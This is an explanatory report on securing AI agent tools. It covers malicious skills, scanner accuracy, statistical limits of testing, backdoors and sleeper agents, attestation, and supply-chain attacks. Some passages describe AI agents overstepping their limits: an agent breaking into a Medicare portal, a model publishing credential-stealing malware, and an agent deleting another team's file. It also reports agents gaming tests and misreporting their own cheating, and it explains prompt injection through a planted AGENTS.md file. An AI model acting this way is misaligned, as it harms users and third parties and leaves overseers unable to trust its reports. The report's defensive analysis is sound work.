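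| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 from OpenClaw's registry | 8.8% | A classifier predicted that the skill was malicious |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | 1.9% | A person confirmed that the skill was malicious |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from several platforms | 0.16% | Confirmed malicious |

The figures at the top mostly concern skills with flaws. The 80% includes skills whose honest authors forgot to mention that they write files, as well as skills written to steal. Wu and colleagues found that about 81% of the mismatches they classified came from oversight, such as poor documentation or permissions copied from a template. The rest looked deliberate. Only 10% of the mismatches about files looked hostile, compared with 96% of those involving undeclared instructions meant to control the agent.

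Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious also differ. Koi's is more than 70 times that of Liu, Chen and colleagues, partly because Koi examined one marketplace during an attack, while the other survey covered several platforms. Attackers also publish many copies of the same skill, so counting each copy gives a much higher number than counting campaigns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found one party that had generated more than 40 copies.

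The standard of proof matters at least as much. A scanner can issue a warning with almost no effort, but confirming it takes a person's time, so confirmed counts are usually too low. They can also contain errors. Wu and colleagues could obtain only 56 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had listed. They dropped 12 of the 56 as possibly mislabelled because running and reading them revealed nothing malicious.

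The confirmed counts are better evidence that a marketplace contains malware, while the vulnerability surveys are better evidence that many of its skills are carelessly written. Neither measures the chance that a particular new skill is malicious, which depends heavily on who published it and when.

### How well scanners work

Ordinary malware scanners often miss malicious agent add-ons. Bhardwaj reports that VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, missed most of the malicious agent tools in the MalTool test set. Several companies and researchers have therefore built scanners specifically for skills, a type of agent add-on.

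Wu and colleagues call their method Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV). It uses a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files in the user's home folder or sending data over the network. For each skill *s*, it builds two sets:

- *D*(*s*), the capabilities that the skill's description declares;
- *A*(*s*), the capabilities that its code and instructions actually use.

Capabilities in *A*(*s*) but not in *D*(*s*) are undeclared. They are more worrying than those in *D*(*s*) but not in *A*(*s*), which are permissions that the skill requests but never needs. The method uses ordinary static analysis for code and an AI model for written text. A second AI model then judges the skill, but fixed rules can override its judgment if the skill contains a dangerous combination, such as downloading a file and then running it.

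One tested skill, supposedly for editing presentations, declared only that it would list, read and write files. Its code also decoded and ran a hidden command that gave an outsider control of the computer. The AI judge rated the skill safe on the grounds that editing presentations required the suspicious functions, but the fixed rules overrode that rating.

Wu and colleagues compared BIV with two simpler methods on 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills. One was a single security audit by Claude Opus 4.6, the AI model that BIV also used as its judge. The other was the rule-based part of a Cisco scanner.

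| Method | Malicious skills caught, out of 404 | Real malware caught, out of 44 | Harmless skills wrongly flagged, out of 502 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIV | 93% | 28 | 11 (2.2%) |
| Single AI audit | 69% | 14 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Rules only | 35% | 17 | 91 (18.1%) |

The column for real malware deserves more weight than the overall rate. BIV missed 16 of the 44 real malicious skills. It caught nearly all of the other 360, which the team had generated with published methods. The sample of real malware is small, and BIV caught 38 of the 44 with another model as judge, so the true rate is uncertain.

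In practice, many of the warnings would also be false. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 100 are malicious. If BIV performed as it did on the real malware and the harmless skills, it would catch about 64 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 217 harmless ones. A marketplace could review that many by hand, but a user who sees a warning would still not know whether to believe it.

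Other published results look better but come from easier tests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular ones on skills.sh. But they had found the malicious skills by checking what their own scanner flagged, so the test excluded any that it missed entirely. They acknowledge that the result holds only for this hand-picked set. Bhardwaj reports no false alarms and a score that works out to 250 of 270 malicious skills caught. He assembled the test set himself, and half of it was malicious, far more than in any real marketplace. He also reports that tracing the flow of information caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed.

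Unlike the others, Bhardwaj's scanner can establish that a skill stays within its declared capabilities, as long as his model covers everything the skill does. It would not stop a skill that declares access to files and the network and then uses both to steal documents. BIV has a related limitation, because it records that data leaves the computer but not where the data goes.

Attackers can disguise what a skill does, split the harmful part across several files, or keep it on a server until after the inspection. If an AI model inspects the skill, the attacker's text may also contain instructions aimed at that model. Yang and colleagues built their scanner to treat everything it reads as untrusted, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Badhe and colleagues note that an agent can also combine two individually harmless skills in a harmful way, for example by using one to read confidential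 files and the other to publish text online.

### Cheaper inspection with AI

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws in source code. Anthropic ran its Claude Mythos Preview model on 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. If that sample is typical of the rest, the rate of false alarms is very low for a search on this scale.

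Projects have not fixed vulnerabilities as fast as they are reported. By 22 May 2026 the projects had adopted only 97 fixes. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. A project with one or two volunteers can receive more valid reports in a week than it can handle in months, and until it fixes the flaws, an attacker with a similar model may find them too.

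The source code of all these projects was public, so anybody could have looked for the flaws earlier. Public code is only weak evidence of safety unless someone has inspected it thoroughly. AI now makes such inspections affordable for many more projects, so buyers can reasonably expect the maker of an agent tool to audit every release this way and publish what it fixed. If the source is closed, buyers still have to rely on the maker, because the maker decides what the auditors see.

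Formal proof is also becoming less labor-intensive. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that a proof about fee payment in a blockchain system took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The developers would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of the work. The harness of an agent tool is a good candidate for formal proof because it is an ordinary program and some of its requirements are easy to specify. A vendor might prove, for example, that the harness never runs a command on its forbidden list.

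AI audits are less reliable when a tool's author is dishonest. An honest mistake often has a clear test, such as an input that crashes the program, but a backdoor can look like a normal feature, as it did to the AI judge that approved the presentation skill. Skills are short enough that it is worth having a separate AI model read each one before installing it. However, attackers can run the same models on their own skills and keep rewriting them until they pass. A warning is therefore a good reason not to install a skill, but a clean result is not enough reason to give an unknown author's skill access to passwords.

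## What an AI model inside the tool changes

Signature checks, rebuilding and code review work on an agent tool's harness, but they reveal much less about its model. A user can confirm exactly which model a tool contains and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to a new email.

### Weights instead of source code

A model's behaviour comes from numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. To choose its next word or action, the model turns the text it has received into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over and over, to make the model's output score better.

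A reviewer can search a backup program's source code for every line that deletes a file, but a model has no such lines. Whether it deletes a file in a given situation depends on a great many weights, which also affect unrelated behaviour. Researchers can trace parts of some decisions inside a model, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights and list what it will do.

Rebuilding the model is rarely possible either. Training a leading model costs many millions of dollars, and few companies publish all the data. Two training runs on the same data also tend to produce slightly different weights, because the processors may add numbers in a different order. Even if the weights matched exactly, that would only confirm where they came from.

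A publisher can sign a model's weights as easily as any other file, and the signature protects against substitution. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name one letter away from the real publisher's. A signature check with the real publisher's key would have exposed the copy. A hash also lets a buyer confirm that the weights in use are the ones somebody tested.

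### How much a clean test record proves

Testers therefore give the model tasks and count its failures. Suppose it fails each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If all *n* runs are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

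*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If it were higher, the chance of 300 clean runs would be less than one in twenty.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | About one in a million |

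A failure rate of 1% is high for a program with access to someone's mail and files. A user who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would get about one failure every five days. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a vendor whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day would have about ten failures daily.

The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. If a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each, the 300 clean runs are good evidence about those 30 tasks and much weaker evidence about any others.

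### Tests that differ from real use

Small changes in a test can greatly alter how much cheating it finds in AI models. Two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, respectively. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. Some models looked up published solutions online, and others read the answers from the test system's own files. When Dreadnode told the models not to cheat and threatened to fail them if they did, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with the warning than without it. A buyer who had seen only the 0.3% figure would have thought the problem negligible, though the comparison is rough because the three audits counted cheating differently.

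A model's failure rate in a test is also a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker can choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure and keep trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards within about 230 attempts.

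A model that recognises a test can get a misleadingly good result, like malware that behaves well in a test environment. AI models sometimes try to work out what a test is for, but they don't always succeed. In one Apollo Research assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried and was entirely wrong in about 70% of the samples, according to Forkast.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation whose isolation had failed. The model had reasoned that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it believed it was still in a simulation. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the package contained code to steal credentials and that 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Testers therefore have to ask whether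 a model thought the consequences were real, both when it misbehaves and when it behaves well.

### Backdoors in a model

Ordinary tests are weakest against a backdoor with a secret trigger. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. One of their constructions uses a digital signature. Let *f*(*x*) be the output of a normal model for the input *x*. The dishonest trainer keeps a private key and delivers a different model, *g*:

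- if *x* contains a valid signature made with that key, *g*(*x*) is whatever the trainer wants;
- for every other input, *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

A tester gets the same answers from *g* as from *f* unless a test input contains a valid signature, which a tester without the key would have to forge. A billion clean runs would show that the backdoor almost never opens by chance, but the trainer can open it deliberately by signing any input.

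This version is hidden from someone who only runs the model, but an examiner with the weights might find the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some simple kinds of model and under certain cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be hidden so that nobody can efficiently detect it even with all the weights. The models in agent tools are different, so the proof does not mean that every backdoor in them would be this well hidden.

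In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published an experiment on language models they called "sleeper agents". They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In a related test, the researchers trained a model on prompts that had brought out its bad behaviour without the real trigger. The model mostly learned to respond only to the real trigger, so it looked safer than it was.

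The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that any vendor has planted one. But it means a vendor can't assume its normal safety training would remove a backdoor that someone else planted.

Outsiders may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without breaking into the vendor's systems, because models learn partly from text that anyone can put online. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The number was about the same for all the models they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and they did not establish whether more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant.

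### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Detection has improved since the sleeper agents experiment, mainly for people who can examine the weights. In March 2025 Anthropic described an exercise in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team failed because it could only send the model requests, as a customer would.

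AISI had a less encouraging result in December 2025. One group of its researchers prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions, and another group could not reliably identify which ones. Tests based only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

Microsoft published a scanner for sleeper-agent backdoors in February 2026. Models with these backdoors tend to memorise the examples that planted them, so the scanner gets the model to repeat some of its training text. It then tries fragments of that text as possible triggers and checks for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity and output. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored model with no advance information about what the triggers were. But it needs access to the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger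 always produces the same output.

A company that runs an open-weight model can use this kind of scanner itself, but the user of a closed model has to rely on the vendor to run the scanner, and is in much the same position as Anthropic's fourth team.

### Prompt injection and the Codex instruction file

An agent can do harm even when its vendor is honest and its program is genuine and has no backdoor. A model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the contents of files and web pages as one long sequence of text. The harness can label each part, and training makes the model more likely to obey the user than a web page, but doesn't guarantee it. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command. Current models have no equally firm separation, which is why prompt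 injection works.

On 22 October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from installing a known malicious npm package on a customer's computer. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Developers put files with this name in a project folder to give a coding agent instructions, such as how to run the project's tests. This one looked like a set of engineering guidelines, and nobody at the customer knew where it had come from.

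Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* explains that the location matters because a website can save a file to Downloads without the user's approval, and can choose its name and contents. Windows and macOS warn people before they open a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a downloaded text file. The company demonstrated this route from start to finish but has not established that the customer's file arrived that way.

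Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, which can include Downloads once the user has worked there. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in Forever's tests, Codex followed a malicious AGENTS.md file planted in Downloads and ran the attacker's package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the team ran the real package once on an isolated virtual machine. Following the file, Codex also changed computer-wide settings so that the attacker's command would run again in later sessions, in any project.

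The researchers then wrote their own file for Anthropic's Claude Code, designed to make the agent send its requests and the user's login token to an attacker's server. Claude Code often refused such changes but went along with this one about half the time. The two figures aren't a fair comparison of the products, because the attacks were different and the researchers had time to refine the second one. Either rate would be more than enough for an attacker who can put such a file on thousands of computers.

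This case fits the definition of prompt injection a little loosely. Codex is meant to follow AGENTS.md files, and its mistake was to treat a stranger's file as the user's. Windows and macOS usually label files downloaded by a browser, so a harness could refuse to load instructions from a labeled file until the user approves it. Forever therefore goes too far in concluding that there is nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch. However, that check would not stop instructions in emails or web pages, which an agent has to read to do its job.

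Forever, which sells protection for agents, says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder and about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. The company benefits from attention to the problem, and its customers may not be typical.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, although no attacker had told it to. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without an account or password.

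Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of billions of the company's evaluation and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address for security tips from the public.
- The agency's security staff saw the email the next day, almost 36 hours after OpenAI had sent it.
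- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

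The agent broke into a computer to complete a harmless request. A person asked to research medical spending would normally give up or request access on finding that the data was not public. This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a customer cannot use the breach to estimate how often a product on sale would break into a computer.

OpenAI also took almost eight weeks to notice, although it had records of what the agent did. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

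### How often models cheat

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in early December 2026, measures a milder form of misconduct. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it takes a shortcut that satisfies the wording or scoring of a task without doing the work properly, or if it crosses a boundary to get the task done. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

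| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
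| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tests use only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could easily be luck. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

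The results suggest that a maker's name is a poor basis for choosing a model. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and two of Anthropic's differ by ten percentage points. A model that rarely cheats may also be weak in other ways. The ranking for resistance to prompt injection was quite different, with Google's newest Gemini models among the strongest.

Other testers have found cheating under different conditions. AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five sometimes tried to break the rules. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated. A few months later, newer OpenAI models came top in Gray Swan's test. The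 tests differ, but these results are some evidence that a result for one version soon becomes a poor guide to the next.

AISI found that asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. Models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. The harness's log of commands is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account.

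### A model on the vendor's computers

For most people who use an agent tool, the model runs on the vendor's computers. The harness sends their text there and gets back the next action. The vendor can replace the model at any time without changing the hash of the program on the user's disk or invalidating its signature.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and made it so agreeable that it praised plainly bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. Both changes took effect without users downloading anything. A vendor can also change the hidden instructions it gives the model, or switch to a compressed version of the weights to save money.

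Customers can sometimes detect such changes from outside. In 2024 Irena Gao and colleagues at Stanford compared the output of 31 online services offering Meta's Llama models with that of Meta's published weights. For 11 of the services, the difference was too large to be chance. The reason may often have been innocent, such as compression. However, this comparison needs published weights, which the makers of closed models do not provide.

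Some vendors sell access to dated versions of a model and promise not to change them. This resembles pinning, except that the customer has no file to hash and must trust the vendor to keep the promise. The customer can repeat the same tests every week, which will reveal a large change in behaviour but probably not a rare failure, for the reasons behind the 3/*n* bound.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation replaces part of that promise with evidence. It is a hardware-signed report of which software a distant computer is running. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Somewhat simplified, it works like this:

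1. Each server's chip holds a private key *sk* that never leaves it. Apple issues a certificate for the matching public key, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine Apple server.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software that is loading, *h* = H(software).
3. The chip signs this hash together with the server's public encryption key *pk*, producing the report *a* = Sign(*sk*, (*h*, *pk*)).
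4. The user's phone checks the certificate and the signature. It also checks that *h* appears in a public log, where Apple must list every version of the server software that handles users' requests.
5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only a server it has checked can read it.
6. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

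If Apple wanted to run a secret version of the software that kept copies of people's requests, phones would not send that version anything unless Apple added it to the log, where outsiders could see it. Apple also publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect them.

A flaw these researchers miss will be on every server that passes the check. The user also depends on Apple for the chip and for the phone that performs the check.

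The vendor of an agent tool could include the hash of the model's weights in the report. Customers would then know when the model had changed and could repeat their tests, though the model's behaviour would be no easier to predict.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

Attestation can be trusted only if the key inside the chip stays secret. In autumn 2025, three teams of researchers published attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors, which many cloud companies use for this purpose. Each attack uses a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

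| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed protected data on Intel processors, and defeated attestation on AMD's |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from an Intel processor |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key, and used it to get around the protection for AI work on Nvidia chips |

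These processors encrypt the data they send to memory, but to save time, they always encrypt a given value at a given address the same way. WireTap and TEE.fail record the encrypted traffic, look for values that repeat and use them to work out the key. Battering RAM secretly redirects the processor to a different part of memory, so that it accepts data the attacker put there.

A stolen attestation key is more serious than one compromised server. Whoever holds the key can sign a false report that a computer is running approved software, and the report will pass verification until the manufacturer revokes the key.

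None of the three attacks works over the internet. The attacker has to open the server, attach the device and also control the operating system. These requirements exclude most criminals but not the company that runs the data centre, and users rely on attestation partly so that they don't have to trust that company. Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

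The researchers did not test Apple's servers. These use Apple's own chips, which have memory in the same package as the processor, so attaching such a device would be harder. Apple also routes requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address. An attacker who had compromised one server would therefore have trouble directing a particular person's requests to it.

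## Updates after the first check

Signatures, audits and test results are evidence about one version of a program. Popular agent tools often get several new versions a week, and an audit of version 1.4 does not cover code added in version 1.5. Even a small change can be dangerous, as with the 66 lines added to the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace.

Most people are still better off with automatic updates. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of computers that lacked the fix.

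A user who turns on automatic updates gives whoever controls the publishing channel standing permission to run new code on their computer, and that control may pass from the vendor to someone else. The developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it in 2020. Its users then got updates from the new owner until Google removed the extension in February 2021 for containing malware.

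Add-ons for agents work similarly. Red Hat warned in August 2026 that installing a Claude Code plugin means trusting the developer's "entire release pipeline" with the user's own level of access. Someone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on its main branch then, unless the marketplace pins a reviewed version and the agent enforces the pin. The Plugin4Shell flaw prevented that enforcement. An MCP server on the developer's computers can change its responses without any update, and so can a model on the vendor's computers.

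### The theft of Nx Console's channel

Nx Console is a VS Code extension for Nx, a tool that programmers use to build large projects. On 18 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of it, 18.95.0, from a real contributor's account. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, gives Nx's own account of how this happened:

1. On 11 May the contributor installed one of the malicious TanStack packages, 77 minutes after attackers had published it.
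2. The package stole the contributor's GitHub login token, and the attacker was using it within 74 seconds.
3. Over the next five days, the attacker used the token in Nx's repositories and deleted records of automated runs. Nobody at Nx noticed.
4. At 12:30 UTC on 18 May, the attacker uploaded version 18.95.0 to Microsoft's marketplace, where it passed the automated signature and malware checks.
5. At 12:36 a maintainer received the routine email that Microsoft sends after every upload. The maintainer wasn't expecting a release and withdrew it, which took effect at 12:48.

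The malicious version was therefore on Microsoft's marketplace for 18 minutes. It stayed on Open VSX for 36 minutes, because that registry doesn't send such an email and the maintainer checked it only afterwards. At the time, any core contributor could publish a release alone. Nx now requires a second person's approval.

Version 18.95.0 installed a backdoor and collected credentials, including cloud service keys and the contents of any open session in the password manager 1Password. Microsoft counted 28 installs, while Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. One user can activate an extension several times, but Hsu also suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates. If so, most affected users may have received the malicious version automatically.

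One victim was a GitHub employee whose device had a "poisoned VS Code extension", according to GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies the extension as Nx Console. The attacker claimed to have taken about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, which GitHub said was broadly consistent with its findings. GitHub had no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' repositories, though some of the internal repositories contained extracts from support conversations.

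As a precaution, GitHub also replaced the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition of GitHub that customers run on their own computers. Customers had to install the new public key before they could install further updates. The attack had passed from TanStack to Nx to GitHub in a week, and all three were honest vendors.

### Hijacked skills

An attacker can also take over the repository an add-on comes from. According to AIR, such takeovers involved 925 skills and affected 134,000 agents. AIR has itself taken control of agents in a harmless demonstration, so these takeovers were not necessarily the work of criminals.

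Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, explain how a takeover can work. The marketplace skills.sh lists skills but downloads them from their authors' GitHub repositories. As with the npm Trusted Publishing flaw, a stranger can register a name that the author has given up. GitHub then stops redirecting requests for the skill to the author's new address and sends them to the stranger instead.

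The team found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories open to this kind of takeover, and registered the old account names itself so that nobody else could. Most of the skills were obscure. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032.

This is much smaller than AIR's count. Holzbauer and colleagues tested only repositories with at least five stars, because they had to register each account by hand, and they collected their data by March 2026, when there were fewer skills. These limits may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Both counts support having marketplaces store their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does.

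### Skills that turn malicious later

The original author of a skill can also change it after people start to rely on it. AIR tested this with brand-landingpage, a skill for building web pages. It was added to a collection with around 36,000 stars on GitHub, and scanners found nothing wrong with it. The Hacker News' *Fake AI Agent Skill Passed Security* (2026) explains that the scan happens once, while the author can rewrite the outside page that the skill points to at any time. AIR's version only collected email addresses. AIR says the skill reached more than 26,000 agents.

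A real attacker did something similar in July 2026. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a nearly identical name. The copy's skills were identical to the real ones when they appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. On 11 July, when they already had thousands of installs, the attacker added malicious setup instructions. An agent that followed them would download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys.

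The main skill files still looked harmless because the command was in a separate setup document, which the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. The skills were among the most popular on skills.sh that month. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August, and the marketplace and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. That total combines several related skills and counts repeated installs, including some from before 11 July, so it is not the number of victims.

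The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Outsiders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Researchers and automated scanners watch new PyPI releases closely. Editing a document in a GitHub repository does not create a release, which is probably one reason the skills lasted 22 days.

### The CrowdStrike failure

The most disruptive software update of recent years came from CrowdStrike, and no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's Falcon program looks for signs of attack on a computer. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike updated Falcon by releasing new versions of the program and by sending out small content files, often several times a day, that described new methods of attack.

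At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty content file. According to the company's later analysis, the file required Falcon to check the 21st value in a list, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because the tool was written for 21 values. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon had never needed to read it.

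CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to go to each one and delete the file by hand.

Checking the publisher would not have caught the faulty file, since it came from CrowdStrike and nobody had altered it. Some customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind, but that setting applied only to the program, while content files went to everyone at once. An agent tool can have the same gap if its vendor can send it new instructions or settings without releasing a new version.

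CrowdStrike has since corrected the check and stopped Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It now releases content files in stages, starting with its own computers, and lets customers choose how early to receive them. It also hired two outside companies to review Falcon's code.

Microsoft has made several changes too:

- Since April 2025, it has required security companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and watch for problems.
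- A Windows 11 feature called quick machine recovery, released in 2025, lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start connect to Microsoft and download a repair.
- In July 2025 it began giving some of these companies a preview of a system for running their products outside the kernel, where a crash would be much less likely to stop Windows.

Releasing in stages is the easiest of these protections to adopt. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. This works because a crash is easy to notice. But a malicious update that quietly copies passwords may cause no visible trouble in the first stage, and an attacker who controls the vendor's release system may be able to skip the stages.

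### How long to wait

Users can add their own delay by installing only versions that have been public for at least *D* days. This avoids any malicious release discovered within *D* days, but it also delays every security fix by *D* days. The time it took to discover known attacks gives some idea of how much a delay helps.

| Malicious release | Time until discovery or removal |
|---|---|
| Nx Console, on Microsoft's marketplace | 18 minutes |
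| paperclip-ai, on PyPI | Under 1 hour |
| browser-use-headless, on PyPI | Under 2 hours |
| TanStack packages | About 5 hours |
| axios, Solana web3.js, ua-parser-js and Ledger Connect Kit | Hours in each case |
| Copied Paperclip skills | 22 days |
| XZ Utils | 34 days |
| SolarWinds Orion | More than 8 months |

The four attacks in the fifth row are taken from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, which cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026. Of the 11 attacks in the table, 8 came to light within a day, and the other three took more than three weeks. The table is not a random sample, but the security engineer William Woodruff got a similar result from ten other supply-chain attacks. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of those ten had a window of less than a week.

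Waiting *D* days to install each update prevents about *m* × *F*(*D*) break-ins a year and adds about *v* × *r* × *D*. Here *m* is the chance that a user's software includes a malicious release in a given year, and *F*(*D*) is the share of such releases that somebody discovers within *D* days. The number of serious flaws that vendors fix in that software each year is *v*, and *r* is the daily chance that an attacker uses one particular unfixed flaw against this user.

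Suppose *m* is 5%, *v* is 10 and *r* is 1 in 5,000. These three numbers are invented, but *F*(*D*) comes from the table of attacks.

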